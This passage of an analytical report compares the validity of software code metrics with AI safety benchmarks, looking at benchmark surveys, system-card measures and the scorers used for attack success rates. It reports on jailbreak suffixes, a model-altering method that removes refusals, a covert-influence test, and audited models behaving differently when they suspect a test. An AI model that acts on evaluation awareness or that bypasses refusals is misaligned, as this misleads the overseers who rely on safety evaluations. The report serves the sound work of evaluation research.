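A ratio between 5% and 10% earns a B for maintainability. If the team changed the assumed development time to 60 minutes per line, the ratio would halve to 3.2% and the project would get an A, though the code and its problems would be the same. The grade may still be useful for tracking a project over time, but a reader who sees only the letter cannot tell how much it depends on the settings.

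A ratio like 4% looks worse than it is, because many of the entries counted as unvalidated metrics, such as the number of files or of failed tests, aren't meant to measure quality. A team that wants to know how many tests failed doesn't need a study showing that the number predicts anything. However, SonarQube lets teams use most of its metrics as conditions in a "quality gate", a pass-or-fail check on the code. A team that blocks a release because of a number is treating it as a sign of quality, even if it wasn't meant as one.

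Older versions of the tool reported some of the 12. *Sonar Code Quality Testing Essentials* (Arapidis, 2012) described the tool's LCOM4 metric, and *Analyzing Complexity and Design*, a book chapter on the same tool, covers response for a class. Users later asked in the company's forum why coupling and depth of inheritance had disappeared. In the thread *How to measure Class Coupling metric with SonarQube*, a Sonar employee answered that "very few people knew what to do with them" and that for most users they were "just noise".

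This is a reasonable way to design a product. A developer who learns that a class depends on 14 others may not know what to do next, while a list of specific problems is easy to act on. But Sonar therefore removed metrics with some research behind them for reasons unrelated to that research. Other metrics remained after they stopped working. When Sulam, in *Need Sonarqube Metrics Definitions for out of box Sonarqube Metrics_List*, asked what a series of undocumented metrics meant, the reply was that Sonar had deprecated or removed them all. No analyser had supplied a value for some of them in several years.

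### Cognitive Complexity

SonarQube scored zero in 2019, but it already included Cognitive Complexity, a metric that researchers would soon test. Sonar had introduced it because the company thought cyclomatic complexity was a poor measure of how hard code is to understand. The metric adds 1 for each break in the straight-line flow of a program, such as a loop or a condition, and another 1 for each level of nesting around it. A sequence of identical logical operators ("a and b and c") adds 1 in total. A switch statement, which chooses among several cases, also adds only 1, while cyclomatic complexity counts every case.

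*An Empirical Evaluation of the “Cognitive Complexity” Measure* (Lavazza, Abualkishik and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. A method with a loop inside a loop inside a condition has a Cognitive Complexity of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If the same three structures follow one another instead, the score is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Cyclomatic complexity is 4 in both cases. Most programmers would probably find the nested version harder to follow.

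Sonar's original evidence for Cognitive Complexity came from 22 open-source projects, where its analysts checked whether developers fixed the code that the tool had flagged for scoring high on the metric. They reported an acceptance rate of 77%. *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026) still describes this figure as the basis of the metric's validity. The figure is weak evidence of validity, because developers might fix flagged code either because they agree that it's confusing or because they want the warning to go away.

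Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) carried out the first independent test of Cognitive Complexity in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code*. They used data from earlier experiments in which people had tried to understand code. Their search returned 7,068 results, and from these and the references of relevant papers they found ten usable data sets, with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 individual evaluations. None of the original experimenters had been studying Cognitive Complexity, so they had no stake in how well it performed.

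The researchers computed the metric for each piece of code and averaged each outcome over the people who had worked on that code. They then correlated the metric with each averaged outcome and combined the correlations in a meta-analysis, a weighted average that allows for real differences between studies. If the metric works, it should correlate positively with the outcomes in the first two rows below and negatively with the others.

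| Measure of understanding | Studies | Pieces of code | Combined correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Time and errors together | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Ratings of how easy the code was | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Correctness on the task | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Brain activity in a scanner | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

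Muñoz Barón and colleagues concluded that Cognitive Complexity was the first metric computed from code alone with validated links to at least some aspects of understanding. They suggested that correctness hardly varied with the metric because people kept working on difficult code until they got it right. This explanation fits the result for time, but it doesn't explain why correctness rose with complexity in some of the studies.

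The correlation of 0.54 isn't directly comparable with the 0.11 that was the best correlation with time among the 121 metrics Scalabrino and colleagues tested. Averaging over people removes individual differences, which were large in Scalabrino's data. Muñoz Barón and colleagues also converted Kendall's τ into Pearson's coefficient, which gives larger values. With the usual formula, r = sin(πτ/2), a τ of 0.11 becomes about 0.17.

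For a team choosing a metric, it matters more whether Cognitive Complexity does better than the metrics it already has. Lavazza and colleagues took the same ten data sets and added older metrics, including lines of code, cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth. They built a model from each metric and used it to predict the time or rating for each piece of code from the others in its data set. Cognitive Complexity clearly beat all the older metrics in only one of the 13 comparisons for time. In one data set, the average error was 32% of the mean time with Cognitive Complexity and 41% with cyclomatic complexity, but in another it was 27% with Cognitive Complexity and 21% with cyclomatic complexity. For ratings, the difference was negligible in 31 of 36 comparisons and slightly favoured an older metric in the other five.

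This isn't surprising. *An empirical study of the correlation of cognitive complexity-related code measures* (Lavazza, 2021) had already found that a few traditional metrics could predict a program's Cognitive Complexity fairly accurately, so Cognitive Complexity has little room to outperform them.

New experiments have produced similar results. Esposito, Janes and colleagues (2023), in *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability*, asked 216 junior developers to rate the understandability of 12 Java classes. Ratings tended to fall as complexity rose, with a correlation of −0.33 for Cognitive Complexity and −0.38 for cyclomatic complexity, the metric it was supposed to improve on. Cognitive Complexity did clearly better on one class, which scored 0 on it but 110 on cyclomatic complexity, which suggests that the class consisted of many methods without any branches. More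 developers called this class easy than hard, while the reverse was true of two other classes with cyclomatic scores above 100. With only 12 classes, though, a single unusual one can make a large difference to either correlation.

The people reading the code may matter more than the choice of metric. In *An empirical study on software understandability and its dependence on code characteristics*, Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto (2023) predicted, with an average error of around 30%, how long programmers took to repair faulty methods. But they had only three participants, all master's students with similar skills. When Kapitsaki and colleagues gave the same methods to seven bachelor's students, none of the metrics, including Cognitive Complexity, correlated with the time taken. When several students fixed the same method, the slowest often took nearly twice as long as the fastest. Both experiments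 are tiny, but a real team is more like the second group than the first.

It had been unclear which of the outcomes in the table deserved the most trust, and a recent result on that question makes the 2020 evidence look stronger. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) had five professional engineers agree on a ranking of eight pieces of code by difficulty, over three rounds of anonymous feedback. They then gave the same code to 44 students and compared 14 common measures of understanding with the engineers' ranking. The time students took to answer questions about the code's output for a given input matched the ranking best, while subjective ratings did poorly. Cognitive Complexity correlates most strongly with time, and four of the nine studies behind that figure had asked people to work out a program's output. This suggests that the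 metric does best on the outcome that matters most, though eight pieces of code is a small sample.

Cognitive Complexity would be a borderline case today under the rules of Nilson and colleagues. Programmers can change a method's score, and rewriting the withdraw method lowered its score from 4 to 3. But the results for correctness conflict, and Nilson and colleagues rejected metrics whose evidence was not consistent enough. The best-supported use is to estimate which of several short pieces of code will take longer to understand. SonarQube instead uses the metric to flag functions as too complex, by default when they score above 15, and only two of the ten data sets contained any code above that level. Muñoz Barón and colleagues therefore couldn't recommend a threshold, and advised developers to keep the score as low as possible. Even that advice goes beyond their data, because they compared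 different pieces of code and did not test whether rewriting one to lower its score makes it easier to understand.

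## How many AI safety measures there are and how they reach evaluation suites

Nilson and colleagues could count software metrics by reading the lists in six tools. AI safety measures are spread across hundreds of papers and company reports, so even listing them takes research. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, and *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 released between 2018 and 2026. The largest review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025), covers 445 articles on benchmarks for language models in general, not just for safety.

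Adding these numbers would not give a total, because the two safety surveys overlap (both include ToxiGen, a test for toxic text) and neither can cover the tests that AI companies build but never publish.

### What the surveys counted

Yu and colleagues searched the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and fairness, along with preprints, for papers that mentioned "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy" in the title or abstract. They then read the benchmarks in batches and recorded how each one worked. They stopped finding new practices after 160 benchmarks but continued to 210 to make sure.

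| Practice | Benchmarks, of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use a fixed data set | 186 | 89% |
| Test only known risks that the developers defined in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Use a pass-or-fail rate as the main or only score | 166 | 79% |
| Test single exchanges, not conversations | 143 | 68% |
| Ground definitions in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

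Reading until nothing new turns up is a good way to discover what practices exist, but a weaker basis for percentages, because the 210 aren't a random sample. Yu and colleagues advise treating the exact counts as indicative. Still, a figure like 81% is far enough from half that a different sample would probably lead to the same conclusion.

Most of these practices limit what a benchmark can show without making it invalid. A typical benchmark in the 81% tries a fixed list of known jailbreaks, or swaps the demographic group in a template sentence to look for bias. It may measure resistance to those jailbreaks very well, but it can't reveal a risk that nobody thought of. Only two of the 210 looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour, one of them by letting several models interact. A pass-or-fail rate also hides severity, because a mild insult and a working bomb recipe each count as one failure.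 But Basili and colleagues also reduced their outcome to fault or no fault, and still learned something about which metrics predicted faults.

Of these figures, the 38% comes closest to measuring validity. However, a framework supplies a definition of harm and doesn't show that the prompts and scorer capture it. The five benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared all drew on AI companies' usage policies, yet the benchmarks' scorers disagreed widely. The other 62% may also have good definitions, since a developer can define harassment sensibly without citing anyone.

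Of the 195 benchmarks, 165 are in English only, and 137 have a GitHub code repository that Solanke calls stale. Solanke doesn't define "stale", and a lack of updates affects some benchmarks more than others. A fixed list of prompts can work for years without an edit, but nobody can rerun a scorer that relies on a discontinued AI model. Solanke puts only seven benchmarks in a "Popular" tier, for those that are community standards or have many citations. These may not be the ones that companies run.

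The catalogue lists 57 new benchmarks for 2023, more than for any other year, and fewer for 2024 and 2025. Solanke suggests that the field is moving from producing benchmarks to refining them. That may be right, but the catalogue may also be missing some of the newest benchmarks, which are the easiest to overlook.

The best-known figure from Bean and colleagues concerns statistics. As Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) report in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, only 16% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. To see why this matters, suppose that one model refuses 90% of 200 unsafe prompts (the number in *XSTest*) and another refuses 93%. Treating the two sets of responses as independent, the standard error of the difference is

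√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.93 × 0.07 / 200) ≈ 0.028

The 95% confidence interval is therefore 3 percentage points plus or minus about 5.5. The second model's true refusal rate might be 8 points higher than the first's or 2 points lower. Comparing the models prompt by prompt could narrow the interval, but a reader who sees only 90% and 93% will probably assume the second model is safer.

Yu and colleagues found that 94% of the safety benchmarks they studied acknowledged uncertainty, but most of those acknowledgements were disclaimers, which take much less work than calculating confidence intervals. Even perfect statistical reporting would address only the benchmarks' reliability, not their validity.

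### From a paper to a system card

Alicia Parrish and colleagues developed the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), Stanford University's evaluation suite HELM adopted it, and Anthropic now reports a BBQ result in its system cards. In one item, a doctor tells a story about two patients, one slim and one obese, and the model is asked which one has had healthy habits recently. The story doesn't say, so a model that picks the slim patient is relying on a stereotype. Yu and colleagues object that such items look nothing like the medical questions people really ask, which are more factual and include more clinical detail. Anyone who uses the BBQ score to predict bias in medical advice therefore needs further evidence, though the objection doesn't refute BBQ as a test for stereotypes.

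Benchmark developers who do more than mention uncertainty mostly check whether their human raters or automatic scorers agree, according to Yu and colleagues. That can take a lot of work. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks. One, who had built a mental health benchmark, held repeated training sessions and several rounds of annotation because clinical psychiatrists disagreed about what counts as harm. Another thought that a benchmark should record such disagreement, since what people consider a harmful stereotype varies by region.

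The disagreement affects validity as well as reliability. If experts hold different but reasonable views of harm, training them to agree produces a reliable score for only one of those views. Software researchers had the same problem with understandability.

Some checks are limited even when the developers take measurement seriously. To illustrate their recommendations, Yu and colleagues built a benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems, based on national survey data and published clinical scales. An AI model scored the responses, and its scores exactly matched an expert's on 77% of 30 sampled items. With so few items, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. The mismatches arose mainly when the expert inferred something the teenager hadn't said outright, and such a benchmark especially needs a scorer that can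 make those inferences.

Peer review might catch some of these problems, but a benchmark can become influential without it. Solanke found that 46 benchmarks, 24% of the catalogue, had appeared only as preprints. (Solanke gives 36%, apparently counting only benchmarks with a known place of publication.) One of the 46, AdvBench, has more than 2,600 citations. Solanke thinks people choosing benchmarks often rely on reputation and headline numbers without reading the methods. This is plausible, but the catalogue contains no data on how people choose.

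Developers may get no feedback after they publish a benchmark. One of the five developers Li and colleagues interviewed put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether any AI company used it. He had planned to keep improving it but gave up, partly for lack of feedback. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark. That developer assumed AI companies would soon train their models on any published prompt, so he gave each data set an estimated expiry date.

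A new benchmark can evidently saturate almost as readily as an old one. Ulurmak and Kurban describe a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which were saturated, meaning they no longer distinguished well between the best models. The saturated share was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old. A company therefore can't assume that a recent test will distinguish between its models.

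The industry developers told Li and colleagues that they didn't use published benchmarks for their own safety decisions. They relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). One suspected that companies publicise safety benchmarks partly for public relations. The sample of five people, recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts, is too small and selective to generalise from. But Anthropic's use of BBQ shows that some published benchmarks do reach companies.

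Tests a company builds itself can be closer to real use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Few academic benchmarks could match the size or realism of this test. But the tasks are internal, so outside researchers can't repeat the test or check whether the flags were right.

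### The measures in one system card

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair has five chapters on safety. These contain 55 sections that each present a test, a group of related tests or another assessment of the model's behaviour. The count excludes introductions, summaries, discussions, a report on a single incident, and the chapters on the model's general capabilities and welfare.

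| Chapter | Sections | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | 8 | Help with known biological weapons, acceleration of AI research |
| Cybersecurity | 9 | ExploitBench, Firefox 147 |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 9 | Harmful requests, child safety, BBQ |
| Safety of agents | 7 | Malicious use of coding agents, hidden instructions in web pages |
| Alignment | 22 | Misleading users, copying of answers, covert side tasks |
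| Total | 55 | |

The total depends on what counts as one measure. Eight of the alignment sections present results from a single automated audit, in which one AI model puts the tested model through simulated scenarios and another scores its behaviour. The total falls to 48 if the audit counts as one measure, and rises if every score counts separately. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a page of notes on Anthropic's method, gives roughly 30 scores for the audit alone, based on 2,300 sessions. If the audit of Mythos 5.1 produced as many, the five chapters would contain about 77 scores, counting only one for every other section.

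Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and in several places it gives reasons to doubt its own measures. The clearest case is a test of how well the model can run a covert influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people, both of which are questions of validity. Anthropic also discusses the blind spots of its automated audit, and it examined the model's internal activity to judge how far to trust the alignment results as a whole.

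The card's executive summary cites no validation study for any of the measures, though few readers would expect such citations there. Evidence for a measure might appear in the paper that introduced it or in Anthropic's internal records. Some measures also need less evidence than others. It is fairly easy to check whether an attack on the Firefox browser works, while the score for political even-handedness depends on what the scorer considers even-handed.

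The research organisation METR also tested the model, and its findings matched Anthropic's assessment that the model posed a low risk in automated AI research. This gives readers an independent result, but it doesn't show that the tests are valid, because two laboratories that run the same flawed test will get the same flawed result.

Anthropic has published figures that bear directly on the validity of the automated audit. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the later card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which also gives figures for earlier models. An AI investigator with access to the audited model's internal activity reviewed each transcript of the audit. A judge model then rated, from 1 to 10, how far the audited model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The judge gave a score of 6 or higher to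 35% of transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result, in either size or direction. This is a fair criticism. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the audit makes them look too safe, but a model might also knowingly play along with a scenario that it considers fictional, and then the audit would make it look too dangerous. The percentages are themselves scores from an AI judge, so they need validating too.

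Once a measure is in a suite, it tends to stay there. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compared the model with Claude Opus 5 on its "standard evaluations" of policy violations, user wellbeing and bias. Keeping the tests the same makes such comparisons possible. Anthropic also noted that the new model's slightly lower results on election integrity were within the margin of error, a kind of statement missing from most of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review. But running a test on more models doesn't make it more valid. Repeated studies of a software metric add confidence only because each one compares the metric with an outcome such as faults.

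### What a count of validated measures would need

Neither Yu and colleagues nor Solanke looked up the validation studies for each measure, as Nilson and colleagues did for software. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) comes closer by testing 56 AI benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity, but it doesn't count the independent studies behind each measure in a suite. The share of measures in a suite like Anthropic's that have independent support is therefore still unknown, and it may not be close to the 4% from the software tools.

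To find out, a researcher would first need a list of measures that identifies each one exactly. A name like BBQ isn't enough, and Yu and colleagues recommend also recording the exact model settings, scorer and scoring rules. A safety measure can change when a company updates the AI model that does the scoring, and a validation study of the old version might then no longer apply. Cyclomatic complexity, by contrast, still uses the formula McCabe published in 1976. The list would also need a rule for what counts as one measure, since the same card can yield 48, 55 or more than 70 depending on the rule.

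Each entry would also need a stated use, because a study might show that a test ranks models correctly without showing how often users will see harmful responses. Yu and colleagues sketch how to estimate users' exposure from a refusal rate, but that estimate would need checking against real traffic.

The researcher would then have to decide which studies count. A paper by the benchmark's own developers is useful evidence but isn't independent. Recording the number and quality of studies for each use, including unfavourable ones, could keep a count of AI safety measures from favouring little-studied measures, as Nilson and colleagues' rules did.

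Private tests are the hardest to validate, because outsiders can't see the prompts and publishing them may ruin the test. An independent body with confidential access might get around this. Li and colleagues suggest that an organisation such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could tell benchmark developers how companies use their work. Such an organisation could also arrange for outside researchers to examine private tests.

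The results should separate measures that failed a validation study from measures that nobody has studied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6 of 48 measures had independent support for their stated use, 4 had evidence against them, and 38 had no studies. Reporting this as "42 of 48 not validated" would be accurate, but it would group 4 measures that a company should probably stop using for that purpose with 38 that may work well.

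## When the same metric name stands for different measurements

When a study finds that a metric predicts faults, the finding applies to the metric as the researchers computed it. Another tool may compute something else under the same name. In *Comparing Software Metrics Tools* (2008), Lincke, Lundberg and Löwe ran several commercial and free tools on three programs and got different values for the same standard metrics on the same code. They also combined the metrics into a simple model of maintainability that ranked each program's classes by how much attention they needed. The ranking changed with the tool, so two teams using different tools on the same program could have chosen different classes to repair.

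### Counting calls and lines

Fan-out, the number of functions that a function calls, is one of the 12 metrics that Nilson and colleagues accepted. They point out that the definition leaves open whether to count every call or only the distinct functions called. Suppose that the Account class had two more methods:

```java
void chargeFees(Limits limits) {
    withdraw(5, limits);
    withdraw(10, limits);
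    withdraw(20, limits);
}

void reopen(String name, int amount) {
    rename(name);
    deposit(amount);
}
```

| Counting rule | chargeFees | reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Every call | 3 | 2 |
| Distinct functions called | 1 | 2 |

The two rules rank the methods in opposite orders, and neither is wrong. The number of distinct functions shows how many functions could break a method if they were changed. The number of calls is closer to how many jumps a reader has to follow.

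Tool makers use both rules, and others. SciTools' *Calls*, which documents a metric in the tool Understand, gives an example in which two calls to the same function count as 2. Understand has a separate metric for distinct functions. MathWorks' *Number of Called Functions* describes a count of distinct functions only and recommends an upper limit of 7. A function that calls the same print function ten times scores 1 on this count, but a team that applied the limit of 7 to a count of all calls would flag it.

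Understand also has a metric labelled FANOUT. According to SciTools' *Outputs*, it counts the parameters and global variables that a function changes, plus one if the function returns a value. A function that calls nothing, changes three global variables and returns a value would score 4 on FANOUT and 0 on both counts in the table.

Response for a class has the same problem. SciTools' *Understand Metrics* defines it as the number of methods in a class, including inherited ones, and leaves out the called methods that Chidamber and Kemerer count. If Account's parent class had 20 methods, the original Account class would score 23 instead of 5. Basili and colleagues found an association between the metric and faults, but that finding doesn't apply to SciTools' version, which Nilson and colleagues apparently still counted among Understand's accepted metrics.

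Even counts of lines of code can differ by a factor of two between tools. In *Investigating Differences and Commonalities of Software Metric Tools*, Aversano, Grasso and colleagues ran nine tools on three Java systems. For the smallest system, the tools reported between 1,191 and 2,467 lines. Four of the nine matched the researchers' manual count of 2,238, and a fifth was off by one line. The highest figure came from a tool that included blank lines inside methods. For the same system's average lack of cohesion of methods (LCOM), values ranged from 0.28 to 46, probably because some tools calculate it as a ratio and others do not.

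Aversano and colleagues found two main causes of the disagreement between tools. Some tools included outside libraries in the analysis and others did not, and the tools also interpreted the definitions differently, for example on whether constructors (the code that sets up a new object) count as methods. The figures for the middle-sized system are less trustworthy because its table repeats several of one tool's values for the smallest system, including the 1,191 lines, which looks like a copying mistake. The other two systems still show that the tools disagree.

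### "Safety score" and "attack success rate"

An AI safety score is harder to check than a line count, which an engineer can verify by hand, because the score's definition includes a scorer that may be another AI model. Solanke went through the metrics in the catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks and grouped those that share a name but measure different things.

Safety scores, for example, measure different things in different benchmarks. NESSiE's safe score measures whether a model withholds information that it is supposed to keep from the user. CASTLE's safety score gives equal weight to each part of what it calls personalised safety, and MedSafetyBench has a weighted score for medical safety. A model that always refused would get a perfect safe score on NESSiE, so the benchmark also reports a joint score, which requires the model to withhold the forbidden information and to provide the permitted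 information in a matching task. The joint score can be much lower than the separate ones, since a model that is safe in 80% of task pairs and helpful in 80% could be both in as few as 60%.

Attack success rates form another group. Some benchmarks count every successful jailbreak, some count repeated successes with the same strategy only once, and some grade how severe each response is. Solanke also includes metrics of how much a defence reduces a model's vulnerability. Refusal rates differ too: depending on the benchmark, a model scores well by refusing harmful requests, by not refusing safe ones, or by declining to answer when it can't be sure.

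Not all of these shared names cause trouble. In Solanke's groups, one benchmark uses "accuracy" for factual answers and another uses it for following rules, but few readers would compare those two numbers. "Safety score" and "attack success rate" are more misleading because they seem to describe the whole model. Solanke concedes that the catalogue doesn't yet give a full count of the metrics that share a name, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

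The evidence is better for attack success rates. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, 23 adopted one from earlier work, and 18 left the definition to the scoring model. Another 23 gave no definition.

Wan and colleagues then measured how much the scorer matters. They collected responses from two older open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, to 520 harmful requests, each with a computed string of characters added to get past the model's refusals. They gave all 1,040 responses to eight scorers taken from the papers. One scorer only looked for refusal phrases, three were trained classifiers, and four were sets of instructions for the AI model GPT-4o. For the same 520 responses from Llama 3, one classifier gave a success rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%.

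All eight scorers agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that a human reader had labelled as successful attacks. When successes are rare, high overall agreement is therefore weak evidence that scorers agree on which attacks succeeded, because nearly everything they agree on is a plain refusal.

The choice of measurement also affected which model looked safer. The human labels were close, at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The classifier from the benchmark HarmBench gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 3 look safer, while OpenAI's moderation classifier gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes it look more dangerous. Only the difference found by OpenAI's classifier remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The HarmBench classifier missed many fake news stories and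 fake reviews. OpenAI's classifier read the responses without the requests and flagged 32 of Llama 3's refusals, mostly because the model mentioned bombs or weapons while declining to help.

The flagged refusals are plain errors, but how to count the fake news stories depends on the definition used. Wan and colleagues distinguish whether a model did what the request asked from whether its output could cause harm. A model that answers a request for fake news with an absurd story has complied, but the story is unlikely to deceive anyone. When labelling outputs by hand, they required a plausible harmful consequence for fake news, but for weapons they counted steps that wouldn't work. That choice is defensible, but another reader could choose differently, and a single researcher did all the labelling.

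The attack success rate also depends on the cutoff. One of the GPT-4o scorers rated responses from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Published papers use both cutoffs and call either result an attack success rate.

Wan and colleagues also tested a method that alters the model itself so that it stops refusing. Under all eight scorers, its success rate was higher than that of the added characters, by between 58 and 91 percentage points. The choice of scorer is therefore most likely to change a conclusion when two models or methods are close, as competing models often are.

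### When the scorer is the same

It might seem enough to use one scorer for every model. Chouldechova and colleagues show that it isn't. Let α be the true rate of bad behaviour, TPR the share of bad responses that the scorer catches, and FPR the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. The expected attack success rate (ASR) is then

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two models both misbehave on half of the requests, and the scorer is right 80% of the time on each. The expected measured rate of misbehavior is still 60% for one model and 46% for the other. These rates would result if the scorer catches 90% of the first model's bad responses and wrongly flags 30% of its good ones, but catches 76% of the second model's bad responses and wrongly flags 16% of its good ones. Reporting that the scorer is 80% accurate on both models would hide this difference.

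Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two scorers often judged a certain kind of safe response to be harmful. Such responses were typical of Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, and rare in other models. The remedy is to measure the scorer's errors separately for each model, but they say researchers rarely do this.

The aggregation rule can differ even within one paper. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. Its researchers generated 392 responses to each request with the first method and judged the most promising one, but generated only one response with the second. Some of the gap may be due to a better method, but the comparison can't show how much. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, at a very high temperature, it produced at least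 one successful response to 83% of them. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with one try each.

That set of requests also fits its label poorly. Its 160 prompts are supposed to be harmful, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of its ten prompts on political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model complied. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

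### Five prompt sets and five scorers

These examples don't show whether prompts or scorers cause more of the disagreement between benchmarks. Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated the two by running all five scorers on their 13 models' responses to all five prompt sets. Only five of the resulting 25 combinations are benchmarks as published. Since every scorer scored the same responses, the differences between scorers can't come from chance variation in what the models wrote.

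The unsafe rate for the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, averaged over the models, shows how far the scorers diverge:

| Scorer taken from | What makes a response unsafe | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | It gives some level of answer | 0.974 |
| StrongREJECT | It is not a refusal, and is specific and convincing | about 0.45 |
| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | about 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | It complies with a request that violates policy, at 4 or 5 on a scale of 5 | about 0.29 |
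| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | about 0.12 |

A reader could not have predicted this order from the descriptions alone. StrongREJECT's criteria for an unsafe response seem stricter than HarmEval's, because a vague answer could raise an ethical concern without being specific or convincing, yet StrongREJECT labelled more responses unsafe. Someone choosing between benchmarks would have to run the scorers to find out how severe they are.

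For each model, Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated the standard deviation of the unsafe rate when only the scorer changed, and again when only the prompts changed. The median across models was 0.155 for scorers and 0.099 for prompt sets. Four scorers would produce a standard deviation of 0.15 if two put a model's unsafe rate at 20% and two put it at 50%. If the rates were 20% and 40%, the standard deviation would be 0.10.

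Both spreads are large, but the evidence that the scorer matters more is weak. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models, and the test of the difference gave p = 0.05. Chance could easily produce such a result with so few models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive. The study also compared only whole scorers, so it can't show whether the AI model, its instructions or the cutoff is responsible for the effect.

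The JailbreakBench scorer's results varied least across prompt sets, with an average standard deviation of 0.056, compared with 0.142 for StrongREJECT. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to JailbreakBench's strict and explicit threshold. That may be part of the reason, but a scorer that rarely labels anything unsafe also has less room to vary. The scorers disagreed most about responses to HarmEval's prompts, which its developers had selected with a classifier for toxic language. Such a classifier favours offensive wording over requests with a clearly right or wrong response.

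The choice of benchmark mattered least for models at the extremes. One model, Gemma 2, always ranked among the three safest of the 13. Two models that somebody had altered to remove their refusals always ranked among the four least safe. In the middle, a model adapted for finance moved across nine positions, depending on the combination of prompts and scorer. (The rankings leave out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which labels nearly everything unsafe.)

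Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested whether benchmarks agree about each of ten categories of harm, including fraud, which passed, and privacy, which failed. A category passes if the first correlation in its row is higher than the second.

| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | Yes |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | Yes |
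| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | Yes |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | Yes |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | No |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | No |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | No |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | No |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | No |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | No |

The difference between passing and failing means little here. With 13 models, a single correlation of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.95. The figures in the table are averages of several correlations, but they all rest on the same 13 models, so a difference like that between 0.842 and 0.813 could easily be noise. The test is also hard to pass when some models comply with almost anything, because such models rank as unsafe in every category and raise the correlations in both columns.

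The drop between financial advice and the last three categories is much larger than the differences that decide who passes. One possible reason is that scorers apply different standards of harm. The prompts they disagreed on most include questions about how surveillance cameras can reveal private information and how someone might react if a company collected sensitive data without consent. One scorer treats a general explanation as harmful, while another requires usable steps. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also matched the categories by label, so two benchmarks' privacy prompts may concern different things. Under either explanation, a reader can't tell from the word "privacy" alone what a benchmark measured.

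### Answer format and scaffolds

A benchmark can also change when someone presents the same questions differently. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 220 questions, once with answer options and once without. The questions came from BBQ, TruthfulQA (which tests for common misconceptions), MMLU (which tests general knowledge), a set of facts about AI, and a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user has expressed.

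| Test | Safe or correct with options | Safe or correct without options | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
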